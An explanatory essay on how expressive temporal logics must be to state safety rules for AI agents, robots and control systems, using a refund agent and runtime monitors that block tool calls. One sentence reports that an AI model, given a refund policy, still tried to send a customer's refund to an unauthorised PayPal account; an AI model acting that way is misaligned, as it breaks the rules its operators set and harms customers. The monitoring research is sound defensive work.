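# How much logical expressiveness AI safety requirements need

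## What is a temporal-logic safety requirement, and what can be added to it?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing the order and timing of events. The philosopher Arthur Prior developed it, and in 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli applied it to programs. Engineers now use it to write safety requirements for robots, cars, payment systems and AI agents, because a computer can check a formula mechanically but not an English sentence. More expressive languages in the family can state more requirements but usually take more computation to reason with, so it matters how much expressiveness real requirements need.

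A customer-service agent can serve as the example. It runs on a large language model and issues refunds by calling software tools, under four rules:

- (A) No refund before approval.
- (B) No single refund above $50.
- (C) Refunds in a session total at most $200.
- (D) A refund may go only to an account that has paid.

Companies and benchmark designers write rules of this kind. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) build a monitor for tool-using agents and illustrate it with a policy close to rules A and B. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, has a rule similar to D that requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with that rule in its instructions, and the model still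 tried to send a credit-card customer's refund to a PayPal account.

### Traces, atoms and formulas

A trace is the sequence of states or events that a system produces as it runs. For the refund agent, each tool call is one step in the trace. An atom is the smallest statement in a formula, and it is either true or false at each step. For example, the atom *refund* is true at exactly the steps where the agent issues a refund.

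Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines atoms with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators that look along the trace:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.

Pnueli's original logic describes infinite traces, which suit a server that never shuts down. A customer-service session ends, and for such cases there is LTLf, the same language read over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give it this grammar, where A stands for any atom:

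φ ::= A | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The other operators are shorthand: F φ is "true U φ", and G φ is ¬F¬φ. Write π, i ⊨ φ for "φ holds at step i of trace π", and number the steps from 0 to *last*. The meaning of each construct is then:

- π, i ⊨ A when A is among the atoms true at step i.
- π, i ⊨ ¬φ when φ does not hold at step i.
- π, i ⊨ φ ∧ ψ when both φ and ψ hold at step i.
- π, i ⊨ X φ when i < *last* and φ holds at step i + 1.
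- π, i ⊨ φ U ψ when ψ holds at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ *last*, and φ holds at every step k with i ≤ k < j.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0.

Some formulas change meaning when the trace is finite. X φ is always false at the last step, because there is no next one, so many authors add a "weak next" that is true there. G F φ means only that φ holds at the last step, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, whereas on an infinite trace it means that φ holds infinitely often.

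Rule A needs nothing beyond LTLf:

(¬refund U approve) ∨ G ¬refund

Either no refund occurs until an approval does, or no refund occurs at all. Without the second half, the formula would also require an approval to happen, and a session in which nobody wanted a refund would break the rule. Here is the "until" part on a four-step trace:

| Step | Event | ¬refund | approve | ¬refund U approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
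| 0 | look up order | true | false | false |
| 1 | refund of $30 | false | false | false |
| 2 | approve | true | true | true |
| 3 | refund of $20 | false | false | false |

The last column is easiest to fill in from the bottom. An "until" holds at a step if its right side holds there, or if its left side holds there and the whole "until" holds at the next step. Step 3 has no approval and nothing after it, so the value is false. Step 2 has an approval, so the value is true. At step 1 there is no approval and ¬refund is false, so the value is false. At step 0 ¬refund holds, but the value depends on the value at step 1, so it is also false. The alternative, G ¬refund, is false too because the trace contains refunds, so the trace violates rule A.

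Swapping steps 1 and 2 puts the approval at step 1, which makes the "until" true there. It is also true at step 0, because ¬refund holds at that step, so the trace satisfies the rule. Both traces contain the same four calls, so a filter that inspects each call on its own would have to treat them alike. Xiao and colleagues use this kind of ordering violation to distinguish their monitor from such filters.

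### Safety properties

In everyday speech any rule that prevents harm is a safety rule. Logicians use the term more narrowly. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of traces and start from the idea that a safety property rules out some "bad thing". The bad thing has to be irremediable. If a trace σ lies outside a safety property P, then σ has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P:

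σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σ₀…σᵢβ ∉ P

Rule A fits because once the agent has looked up the order and paid out $30 without approval, nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. Rules B, C and D also fit, since any violation of them happens at an identifiable refund.

By contrast, no unfinished session can violate the rule that every refund must lead to a confirmation message, G(refund → F confirm), because the message may still come. If the session ends, the rule can be judged only then, which is too late to block anything. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of requirement a liveness property, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the "until" formula ¬refund U approve combines the safety property "no refund before approval" with the liveness property "approval eventually happens".

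*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safety property of an agent's plan more broadly, as a formula in any of several temporal logics, which would include the confirmation rule. The narrower sense is more useful for enforcement because it limits the term to rules that a monitor can uphold by stopping the agent in time.

Safety properties also have a convenient standard form, which uses operators that look backwards. O φ ("once") holds at a step if φ holds there or held at some earlier step. Every safety property that LTL can define has a formula G α in which α refers only to the present and the past, a result that Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*, trace to work of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Rule A becomes:

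G(refund → O approve)

This version is equivalent to the earlier one and closer to the English. It also shows what a checker has to store, which for rule A is a single bit recording whether an approval has occurred.

### What "expressive" means

A formula divides traces into allowed and forbidden. One logic is more expressive than another if it can define every such division that the other can, and some that the other can't. Backward-looking operators make formulas shorter and easier to read, but this convenience is separate from expressiveness. Over finite traces, a logic with only past operators defines exactly the same sets of traces as LTLf.

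A formula's atoms and operators limit which traces it can distinguish. If the only atoms are *refund* and *approve*, no formula can distinguish a refund of $40 from one of $4,000. De Giacomo and Vardi recall that LTLf has exactly the power of first-order logic over finite orderings, where variables stand for steps and formulas can compare their order. This logic can express a great deal but not parity, so no LTLf formula picks out the traces of even length or captures "the agent writes an audit entry at every second step, and perhaps at others too". De Giacomo and Vardi close this gap by adding regular expressions, which leaves the worst-case complexity class unchanged.

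### Seven additions

Requirements may call for more than LTLf over plain yes-or-no atoms in several ways, and for each there is an established logic.

Time bounds come first. LTLf knows the order of steps but not the clock, and in the monitor of Xiao and colleagues "next" means the agent's next action, however long that takes. Suppose approvals lapse after 24 hours. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches an interval to the operator:

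G(refund → O[0, 24 h] approve)

*Expressive Completeness for Metric Temporal Logic* (Hunter, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2012) gives the standard example of a requirement that LTL cannot express over continuous time, which is that every request gets a response within one time unit. What metric temporal logic (MTL) can express depends on which constants its time bounds may use. "Two refunds within the next hour" has no MTL formula if every bound must be a whole number of hours. If half-hour bounds are allowed, a formula can cover the three possible cases: both refunds fall in the first half-hour, both fall in the second, or one falls in each (with a little care at the boundary).

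Rule B brings in arithmetic atoms, statements about numbers in place of bare propositions:

G(refund → amount ≤ 50)

The logic is LTL modulo theories, in which each atom is a statement in a fixed theory, such as linear arithmetic over the integers. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante define the finite-trace version in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces* (2022). The comparison in rule B involves only the current call, so software outside the logic could evaluate it and pass on "true" or "false".

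The refund agent has no use for real-valued signals, but a machine with sensors does. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical conditions on continuously varying quantities to MTL. Maler and Ničković describe a requirement on a signal x: its absolute value stays below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. As a formula:

G(|x| < 6 ∧ (trigger rises → F[0, 600] G[0, 300] |x| < 1))

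STL can also return a number instead of a yes or no. This number, called the robustness, measures how far the signal is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. For a condition f > c, it is f − c; "not" flips the sign, "or" takes the larger value, and "always" takes the lowest value over the period. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) compares two runs of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One run passes with a robustness of +0.048, and the other fails with −0.198 because its output exceeded the limit by as much as 0.198.

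A cross-step comparison relates a value at one step to a value at another. Suppose the shop keeps a refund budget, and the amount is 0 at steps without a refund. Write budget′ for the budget at the next step. Correct bookkeeping is then:

G(budget′ = budget − amount)

Geatti and colleagues include such next-value terms in their logic, in a weak form that causes no violation at the last step and a strong form that requires a next step. These terms extend rule B's arithmetic much more than they appear to, because they let a formula carry a number along the whole trace and so build a counter.

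Rule D speaks about accounts in general, and nobody can list in advance every account that might turn up. It calls for a quantifier, "for every" (∀) or "there is" (∃):

G ∀a (refund_to(a) → O paid(a))

The variable *a* refers to the same account at the refund and at the earlier payment, however many steps lie between them, so rule D belongs to first-order temporal logic. Geatti and colleagues also allow quantifiers, but only inside an atom, with no temporal operator in their scope, whereas in rule D the operator O is inside the scope of ∀. This distinction is an old one in the field. Konur (2008) notes in *A Survey on Temporal Logics* that temporal operators within the scope of quantifiers can make a logic undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles every question about its formulas. In their PayPal case, Kamath and colleagues avoid referring to the history by using the shop's records.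 Their condition checks whether the proposed payment method matches the one on the order, and the answer is available at the moment of the refund.

For rule C the agent's refunds have to be added up. Counting, summing and averaging over many events go by the name of aggregation:

G(SUM(amount over all refunds so far) ≤ 200)

Versions of metric first-order temporal logic with aggregation operators have such terms built in. Next-value terms offer another route. Let *total* be the sum of all refunds before the current step:

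total = 0 ∧ G(total′ = total + amount ∧ total + amount ≤ 200)

A third approach, used in the monitor of Xiao and colleagues, is to keep the sum outside the logic. Ordinary code updates a counter at each event, and the formula only compares the counter with a constant. For example, their rule G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2) allows at most two transfers.

Probability is the odd one out. An operator who accepts that the agent will sometimes fail might ask for rule B to hold throughout a session with probability at least 99%:

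P≥0.99 [G(refund → amount ≤ 50)]

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has formulas of this shape, and Dantas and colleagues list it among the languages for agent safety. Such a requirement applies to the distribution of traces that a system produces, so no single trace satisfies or violates it. It separates acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, whereas the other additions separate acceptable traces from unacceptable ones.

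### Three uses of one formula

How much difficulty an addition creates depends on what the formula is used for. In monitoring, a program checks one trace, either as it unfolds or afterwards from a log. Xiao and colleagues' monitor can block a proposed tool call before it runs, or replay a finished session and score it. It works without information about the agent's internals.

Verification asks about every trace that a system could produce. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the system's set of traces must lie inside the property. That takes a model of the system, which is hard to come by when a language model chooses the actions. (Dantas and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, for checking a plan before, during or after its execution, so their term takes in monitoring.)

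Synthesis starts from the formula alone and builds a system that satisfies it. In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2015) divide the atoms into those the system controls and those it does not. The formula is realisable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it however the uncontrolled atoms change. Synthesis can also produce a shield, a component that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that would lead to a violation.

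A formula can be easy to monitor but impossible to realise. Suppose we add to rule A the requirement that every refund request eventually leads to a refund, G(request → F refund). Many traces satisfy both rules, and a monitor can easily recognise them. But a human supervisor decides whether to approve a refund. If a customer requests one and the supervisor never approves it, the agent must break one of the rules, so no system can guarantee both.

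Rule C shows how the work grows from monitoring to verification to synthesis. A monitor performs one addition and one comparison per refund. A refund workflow that enforces rule B and stops after four refunds satisfies rule C, because four times $50 is $200, but verifying this requires reasoning about every possible sequence of amounts at once. No algorithm can always settle such questions for unrestricted formulas with next-value terms. A synthesis tool has to handle the same arithmetic while also choosing actions for the agent that work against every possible customer.

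## When does a requirement about numbers or data need more than yes-or-no propositions?

A requirement can mention a number and still need only yes-or-no propositions. For rule B (no refund above $50), code outside the formula can compare the refund with $50 and pass on the result as a proposition, say *small*. The monitor then checks G(refund → small), which is plain LTLf.

The comparison in rule B is a pointwise atom, meaning that code can compute its truth at the current step from the current event and stored values. If every atom in a requirement is pointwise, a monitor can run a propositional formula even when the requirement mentions numbers or data. Xiao and colleagues build their whole monitor on that principle. However, the stored values may need more memory than anyone can fix in advance, and a shortcut that works for monitoring may fail in verification or synthesis.

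### From comparisons to propositions

A monitor works with actual amounts, but a tool that checks whether a set of requirements is consistent has no trace and must search for one. That search has to exclude impossible combinations, such as an amount that is both below 20 and equal to 50. In *Property Specification Patterns at Work*, Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues give a way to do this with ordinary LTL tools for numerical atoms of the forms x < c and x = c, where x is a real-valued variable and c is a constant.

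Suppose that refunds of $20 or more need a manager's sign-off, and that refunds above $50 remain forbidden. Write x for the amount. The two thresholds cut the number line into five parts, and four of them get a proposition:

| Amount | True proposition |
|---|---|
| x < 20 | q₁ |
| x = 20 | e₁ |
| 20 < x < 50 | q₂ |
| x = 50 | e₂ |
| x > 50 | none |

Each comparison then turns into a combination of propositions:

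- x < 20 becomes q₁.
- x = 20 becomes e₁.
- x < 50 becomes q₁ ∨ e₁ ∨ q₂.
- x = 50 becomes e₂.

"At most 50" means below 50 or equal to it, so it becomes q₁ ∨ e₁ ∨ q₂ ∨ e₂, and "20 or more" becomes ¬q₁. The shop's two rules are now:

G(refund → (q₁ ∨ e₁ ∨ q₂ ∨ e₂)) ∧ G((refund ∧ ¬q₁) → signoff)

So far a solver could still make q₁ and e₂ true at the same step, which would describe an amount below 20 and equal to 50. The method therefore adds one side condition for every pair of propositions:

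G¬(q₁ ∧ e₁) ∧ G¬(q₁ ∧ q₂) ∧ G¬(q₁ ∧ e₂) ∧ G¬(e₁ ∧ q₂) ∧ G¬(e₁ ∧ e₂) ∧ G¬(q₂ ∧ e₂)

Narizzano and colleagues prove that some trace satisfies the original formula exactly when some trace satisfies the translation together with its side conditions. To get from the original to the translation, take a trace with real amounts and mark each step with the part of the number line that its amount falls in. To get back, pick any number from the part that each step names, such as 35 for q₂ or 70 where no proposition is true. Any choice works, because the formula cannot tell 35 from 36. (Whole-number amounts call for one more check. There is no whole number between thresholds of 20 and 21, so a further condition would have to rule out q₂.)

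A variable with n thresholds needs 2n propositions and n(2n − 1) side conditions, and the full translation is at most quadratically longer than the original. The researchers used this translation to check sets of up to 1,920 generated requirements, with 160 variables and up to 8 constants, in under 500 seconds of processor time.

An earlier paper on the method, *Consistency of Property Specification Patterns with Boolean and Constrained Numerical Signals* (2017), applies it to 75 requirements for a robot arm, with 14 yes-or-no signals and 20 numerical ones. The model checker NuSMV took 37 seconds to find a behaviour that satisfied them all. The researchers then added requirements that conflicted with an existing one, which limited a joint to 10 degrees per second when an object was closer than 20 cm. The additions said that the joint must exceed 15.5 degrees per second whenever the arm moves,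 and that the arm must at some point move with an object 10 cm away. NuSMV correctly found that no behaviour could satisfy the enlarged set, although it used only yes-or-no propositions.

Some requirements compare two quantities at the same step, such as "the refund is at most the price paid". These don't fit the forms x < c and x = c, but they still need no stronger temporal logic. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) treats each linear constraint as a symbol and keeps only the combinations of true and false that actual numbers can satisfy. For x > y and y ≥ 0, all four combinations are possible, so the automaton distinguishes four kinds of step.

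Geatti and colleagues prove that if no atom refers to a value at the next step, LTLf modulo theories can define only the patterns of propositions that LTLf can already define. This is because the data at different steps are then unrelated, so a proposition can replace each atom.

Next-value terms remove this guarantee. Recall that LTLf cannot require an audit entry at every second step while leaving the other steps free. With a variable x that counts the steps, the requirement is easy to state:

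x = 0 ∧ G(x′ = x + 1 ∧ (x is even → audit))

Here x′ is a weak next-value term. The test for evenness applies to each step separately, so the extra expressive power comes from x′ = x + 1, which relates the value of x at each step to its value at the next.

### The four refund rules

Rule A (no refund before approval) takes one bit of memory, and rule B takes none.

Rule C (at most $200 per session) becomes pointwise if a counter outside the formula holds the total so far. If all refunds are in whole dollars, the counter isn't necessary, because only finitely many totals are within the limit and an automaton can have a separate state for each. This technique, called finite-domain expansion, replaces a variable with a list of its possible values.

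For rule C the automaton needs 202 states, one for each whole-dollar total from $0 to $200 and one for "violated". None of these states can merge. For example, the agent may pay out another $50 when the total is $150 but not when it is $151, so those two totals need separate states. The same argument applies to any other two totals. If refunds can include cents, the automaton needs 20,002 states.

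The matching formula is even larger. Let S(t) be the requirement that the rest of the session stays within the limit when the agent has already refunded $t. S(t) holds if no further refund occurs, or if the next refund is some amount a ≤ 200 − t and S(t + a) holds from the following step onwards. With rule B capping each refund at $50, the definitions of S(0) to S(200) contain 8,775 cases for the next refund in whole dollars, or 87,502,500 in cents. LTLf also cannot define S(t) once and refer back to it, so the whole-dollar formula, written out in full, would spell out about 10⁶⁰ sequences of refunds. A cleverer formula might be shorter, but a counter can track the total with 8 bits for dollars or 15 bits for cents.

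Rule D allows refunds only to accounts that have paid. If the shop has k known accounts, a conjunction of k propositional rules can replace the quantifier:

G(refund_to₁ → O paid₁) ∧ … ∧ G(refund_toₖ → O paidₖ)

Each rule needs one bit of memory, and a monitor can run the rules side by side, so 1,000 accounts take 1,000 bits. But if a tool merges the rules for k accounts into one automaton, that automaton may need 2ᵏ states, one for each set of accounts that could have paid so far, plus a violation state. For 20 accounts, that is more than a million states.

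If customers can open new accounts while the agent is running, no finite list of propositions can cover every account. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, handle such open-ended data with a first-order temporal logic that they first developed for checking Android apps. Its quantifiers range only over values that occur in the trace, so a monitor never has to check every possible phone number or account. As a result, the logic cannot express a rule about all phone numbers that are not in the contact list.

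Bauer and colleagues also show that for some formulas, any monitor must grow as the trace gets longer. Rule D is an example. Take two histories that differ only in whether account 17 has paid. If the next event is a refund to account 17, a correct monitor must allow it in one case and block it in the other, so it has to store whether that account has paid, and likewise for every other account.

### Four senses of "need"

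Whether rule C "needs" arithmetic depends on what "needs" means, and people who disagree about how much expressiveness safety requires may be using the word differently.

In the strictest sense, a requirement needs a richer logic if no formula of the smaller logic, however long, allows exactly the traces that satisfy the requirement. Theorems about expressiveness use this sense. The audit rule needs more than LTLf in this sense, and so does rule D if the number of accounts is unlimited.

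A weaker claim is that a formula exists but is too large to use, which is clearly true of Rule C in cents. The size limit depends on the tool, but the 202-state automaton for whole dollars would be small enough for any tool.

A propositional formula can handle other requirements with outside bookkeeping, where ordinary code stores some values and computes the atoms from them. Rule C needs a running total, and rule D needs a set of accounts. The audit rule needs only a single bit that flips at every step, so a requirement can be impossible to express in LTLf and still be trivial to monitor.

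Code can often turn a comparison between steps into a yes-or-no proposition too. Felli and colleagues give an example from online auctions, where sellers' accomplices drive up the price. One suspicious pattern is a bid that comes a while after the previous one and is at least 20% higher. Code that stores the last price can check the 20% condition as soon as a new bid arrives.

Lastly, "need" may mean only that the richer notation is more convenient. An engineer can read and change "amount ≤ 50" more easily than a proposition called *small* whose definition is in another file. For a shop with five fixed accounts, the quantifier in rule D saves writing the same rule five times, once for each account.

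For monitoring, the bookkeeping sense is usually the most useful of these, because it determines what has to be stored and who has to write the code. It also makes rich logics seem less necessary than they are for other purposes.

### Where outside bookkeeping fails

This approach first becomes difficult when the data are unbounded. The set of paying accounts in rule D has no maximum size, so a monitor that stores it cannot be guaranteed to run in fixed memory, though in practice a database can handle this. Rules about future events are harder, such as "every account that the shop charges eventually gets a receipt". The code must record an obligation for each charged account, clear it when the receipt goes out, and report any that remain at the end. A programmer who writes this code has written a monitor for first-order temporal logic by hand, and the propositional formula adds almost nothing.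 Checking that formula for consistency would also miss any mistake in the code.

Reasoning about future values is another weak point. Felli and colleagues consider the requirement that x never decreases and at some point equals 2:

G(x′ ≥ x) ∧ F(x = 2)

Code that remembers the previous value of x can settle both conditions at every step. Here is what happens when x takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 4:

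| Step | x | x ≥ previous value | x = 2 | State of the automaton | Can the trace still satisfy the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no previous value | false | waiting for 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | true | false | waiting for 2 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | true | false | waiting for 2 | no |
| 3 | 4 | true | false | waiting for 2 | no |

At step 2 the requirement becomes impossible to satisfy, because x has risen above 2 and isn't allowed to decrease. But the propositions and the automaton's state are the same as at step 1, so a monitor that reads only propositions would allow the value 3 and keep waiting. To block the step in time, the monitor must also check whether x ≤ 2, because the requirement can be satisfied from the waiting state only while that holds.

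Felli and colleagues compute conditions of this kind and attach them to the automaton's states. They identify several classes of constraints for which this computation always finishes, but they also prove that no algorithm can give the correct verdict for every requirement that compares values across steps. If a requirement makes no such comparisons, the automaton's state is enough to determine whether a violation is permanent.

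Synthesis with yes-or-no propositions can go wrong when the environment picks a number. Suppose a customer names an amount, and the agent must pay at least that much but never more than $50. With the atoms *enough* (payment ≥ request) and *small* (payment ≤ 50), the requirement is G(enough ∧ small). A synthesis tool that treats both atoms as propositions under the agent's control will report that the requirement is realisable, because the agent can make both true at every step. But if a customer asks for $80, no payment can satisfy both.

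Side conditions like those for the thresholds do not fix this, because they only exclude combinations that can never occur, and *enough* and *small* can both hold, for instance when the customer asks for $30. The tool needs information about which combinations the agent can still choose after the customer has chosen. In *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023) compute this information from the arithmetic and add it to the formula.

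### Sorting requirements into classes

We can compare requirements from different fields by labeling each with the minimum a monitor needs to check it. A requirement can have more than one label. For example, "no refund above $50 unless a manager approved it within the last 24 hours" is both time-bounded and pointwise.

A condition counts as "pointwise data" if it can be checked from the current event alone, or from the event and a fixed reference such as a price list. Stored counters also produce pointwise atoms, but they have their own class because someone has to define and maintain the counter. A rule over a short, fixed list of objects does not count as "quantified" because it can be expanded into a few simpler rules.

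Requirements that involve counting or summing fall into two classes. Rule C involves one total per session, so a single stored counter is enough. A limit of $500 in refunds per customer in any 30 days counts as aggregated, because the monitor needs a total for each customer who turns up. It must also store each refund with its date so that it can subtract the refund from the total after 30 days.

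A requirement is "not formalisable" when no agreed computation can decide from the recorded events whether one of its atoms is true. In "never mislead a customer", the temporal part is "always", and the only difficulty is defining "mislead". If the shop accepts a trained classifier's output as the definition, the requirement becomes propositional, but the monitor makes the same mistakes as the classifier.

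| Class | What marks it | Example | What a monitor stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely propositional | Only events and their order | No refund before approval (rule A) | A fixed number of bits |
| Time-bounded | A limit in clock time | Approval at most 24 hours before the refund | The time of the latest approval |
| Pointwise data | A condition on values in the current event | No single refund above $50 (rule B) | Nothing |
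| Stored counters | A fixed number of running counts or totals, each with a constant limit | Refunds in a session total at most $200 (rule C) | One number |
| Cross-step comparison | A value at one step against a value at another | No refund larger than the one before it | The previous amount |
| Quantified | "Every" or "some" over objects that nobody can list in advance | Refunds only to accounts that have paid (rule D) | A growing set of accounts |
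| Aggregated | Counts, sums or averages over open-ended groups or moving time windows | At most $500 per customer in any 30 days | Recent refunds, by customer and date |
| Not formalisable | An atom that no agreed computation can settle | Never mislead a customer | No stored value is enough |

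## What do catalogued robot and control-system requirements need?

Roboticists already write many of their requirements in LTL, so robotics is a natural field to sort first. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) collects 245 mission requirements from papers that four major robotics venues published between 2013 and 2017. One requires a robot to patrol a site and read the gauges at four checkpoints to decide whether any machines need shutting down.

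The researchers grouped the requirements by the problem each poses and created a template formula for each recurring problem. They wrote each template in both LTL and CTL, a related logic with operators for "in every possible future" and "in some possible future". The catalogue has 22 patterns for where a robot goes, what it avoids and how it reacts to events.

### Patterns for visiting places

"Visit the kitchen and then the office, and stay out of the office until then" is an ordered visit:

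F(kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen)

The second half has almost the same shape as rule A (no refund before approval).

Another pattern limits the number of visits. For at most three visits to a location l, the formula is:

¬F(l ∧ X F(l ∧ X F(l ∧ X F l)))

The part after the negation describes a robot that is in l at four different steps, so the whole formula forbids a fourth visit. A rule that allows at most n visits takes n + 1 layers. (The catalogue prints the pattern as the exact negation of "at least n", which allows only n − 1 visits.) The formula grows much more slowly than the one for rule C, the $200 limit per session, because refunds come in many sizes while a visit always adds one. It counts steps rather than arrivals, so a robot that stays in the room for four steps breaks the rule. Replacing l with ¬l ∧ X l, "outside now and inside at the next step", makes the formula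 count arrivals.

The "fair visit" pattern seems to need a comparison between counters. By its description, the numbers of visits to the locations on a list may differ by at most one. The formula has no counters and instead regulates the order of visits:

G(l₁ → X(¬l₁ W l₂)) ∧ G(l₂ → X(¬l₂ W l₃)) ∧ G(l₃ → X(¬l₃ W l₁))

W is "weak until", which does not require its right side ever to become true. After visiting a location, the robot may not return there before it has visited the next one on the list. But the sequence l₁, l₂, l₁, l₃, l₂, l₁ satisfies this formula with three visits to l₁ and only one to l₃, so the formula does not guarantee the described behavior. LTL can express a stronger requirement, that the counts stay within one of each other throughout the mission. A monitor for this only has to remember which locations are one visit ahead, which takes one bit per location.

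### What the coverage figures measure

To test the catalogue, Menghi and colleagues took 436 requirements written in English from two robot-development tools, Spectra and LTLMoP. Two researchers read each requirement independently, and they could express 370 of them with the patterns. Interpreting the English caused more difficulty than expressing the requirements in logic. At least one researcher found 102 of the 370 ambiguous, and the two chose different patterns for another 156 that both had thought clear. They chose the same patterns for only the remaining 112.

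A second test used 1,251 requirements that engineers and researchers had already written as formulas, and the patterns covered 1,154 of them. The other 97 don't fit the pattern catalogue, but LTL or CTL can express them all. Automatic matching at first recognised only 424 of the 1,216 formulas from Spectra. The researchers counted most of the rest among the 1,154 only after adding variants of the reaction patterns, accepting simple statements about the starting state and rewriting formulas that used past operators.

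The origin of the formulas matters more for the question of expressiveness. Spectra accepts only GR(1), a fragment of LTL for which synthesis takes comparatively little computation. A GR(1) guarantee can restrict the starting state, restrict each step and the one after it, or require something to happen infinitely often. The 1,216 Spectra formulas therefore all fit LTL, and 428 of the 436 English requirements came from Spectra files too. An engineer who wanted a deadline in seconds had to drop it or represent it with propositions before the requirement could enter the sample. Only 35 formulas came from elsewhere, and 22 of those were in PCTL, a probabilistic logic. Menghi and colleagues converted these 22 to CTL by replacing each probability with "on every possible future".

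The choice of papers also favours simple requirements. Menghi and colleagues kept only papers whose titles suggested robot movement and removed keywords that described an action alone, such as "balance". Tasks like keeping a robot balanced call for conditions on real-valued signals. The researchers left time, space and probability to future work.

Older, more general catalogues had already expanded to cover real time and probability. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published patterns for software properties in 1999, Konrad and Cheng added real-time patterns in 2005, and Grunske added probabilistic ones in 2008. Autili and colleagues merged the three sets of patterns in 2015. Engineers evidently had requirements that the original patterns could not express.

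Even in the robot catalogue, a proposition can depend on numeric data. In one scenario that the researchers developed with two robotics companies, a hospital robot fetches supplies, and a second robot must come to help "if the item is heavy". The formula needs only an atom *heavy*, but code has to compare the item's weight with a threshold, so the requirement is pointwise data under the previous section's classes. The catalogue is good evidence that LTL's operators suffice to express the order of a robot's movements, but it is little evidence of how often the atoms need arithmetic.

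### Signals that spike, oscillate and overshoot

Control engineers often care about the shape of a signal. In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues (2021) drew up a taxonomy of signal requirements from the research literature and their experience in the aerospace industry. It covers limits on a signal's value, spikes, oscillations, relationships between signals, rise and fall times, and overshoot (how far a signal passes its target before settling). Of the three logics they compared (STL, an extension called STL*, and signal first-order logic, or SFO), only SFO could express every type of requirement in the taxonomy.

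STL falls short because its atoms compare a signal with a constant. Suppose a signal x must never rise by more than 5 within two seconds. Take any STL formula, and say that its largest constant is 100. If x jumps from 101 to 105, it obeys the rule, and if it jumps from 101 to 107, it does not. But every comparison with a constant comes out the same for both signals, so the formula cannot tell them apart. STL* closes this gap with a "freeze" operator, which stores the current value for a later comparison. SFO treats the signal as a function of time and quantifies over moments:

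∀t ∀d ∈ [0, 2]: x(t + d) − x(t) ≤ 5

Oscillation requirements tend to need a cross-step comparison in continuous time, because the amplitude is the difference between a signal's values at a peak and a neighbouring trough, and the times of the peak and trough are not known in advance.

SFO can quantify over values as well as times. *Trace-Checking CPS Properties* (2020), which introduces another logic for signals, has the example of an angular rate that must stabilise around some value c of at most 1.5 degrees per second. With a tolerance ε, we can write:

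∃c ≤ 1.5 ∃t ∀u ≥ t: |rate(u) − c| ≤ ε

The quantifier over c is not needed, because the formula is equivalent to saying that, from some moment on, the rate never exceeds 1.5 + ε and no two of its values differ by more than 2ε. This version still compares the signal at two arbitrary moments, and that comparison is harder to remove. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) describes a fragment of SFO that excludes both versions, because it bans quantifiers over values and allows each subformula only one free time variable.

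STL can express requirements on spikes, rise times and overshoot with ordinary thresholds and deadlines if the engineer knows the target value and when the signal should start moving towards it. An automotive catalogue by Kapinski and others has STL templates for many of these shapes. *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli, 2026) tested such templates on a drone and an aircraft and found that they work only if the desired value changes in jumps, or if the tool holds it constant between its control points. Most applications connect those points with straight lines, so the desired value changes gradually and doesn't trigger a template that waits for a jump.

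Their alternative is to write the requirement in terms of frequencies. At each moment, a program takes a short window of the signal and breaks it down into sine waves. A spike then appears as strong high-frequency components, and an oscillation as a sharp peak at one frequency. Overshoot appears as a component that is stronger in the actual signal than in the desired one. The researchers merged the automotive and aerospace taxonomies into ten classes and concluded that six would benefit from this treatment:

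- spikes
- oscillations
- steady-state error (the gap that remains after a signal has settled)
- rise and fall time
- overshoot
- settling time

The other four classes are limits on values without time intervals, limits on values with time intervals, mathematical relations between signals, and timed relations between events. These are easier to state directly over time. On traces where both time-based and frequency-based formulas applied, they captured the intended property about equally well, but the frequency-based formulas were more robust to constant offsets and high-frequency noise.

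Code outside the temporal formula does the breakdown into sine waves. It stores a window of recent samples and computes the strength of each frequency. Each strength is then a signal like any other, which the formula can compare with a threshold. An oscillation requirement that plain STL can't express can therefore still become pointwise for a monitor, provided that someone chooses a suitable window. A shorter window locates an event more precisely in time but measures its frequency less precisely.

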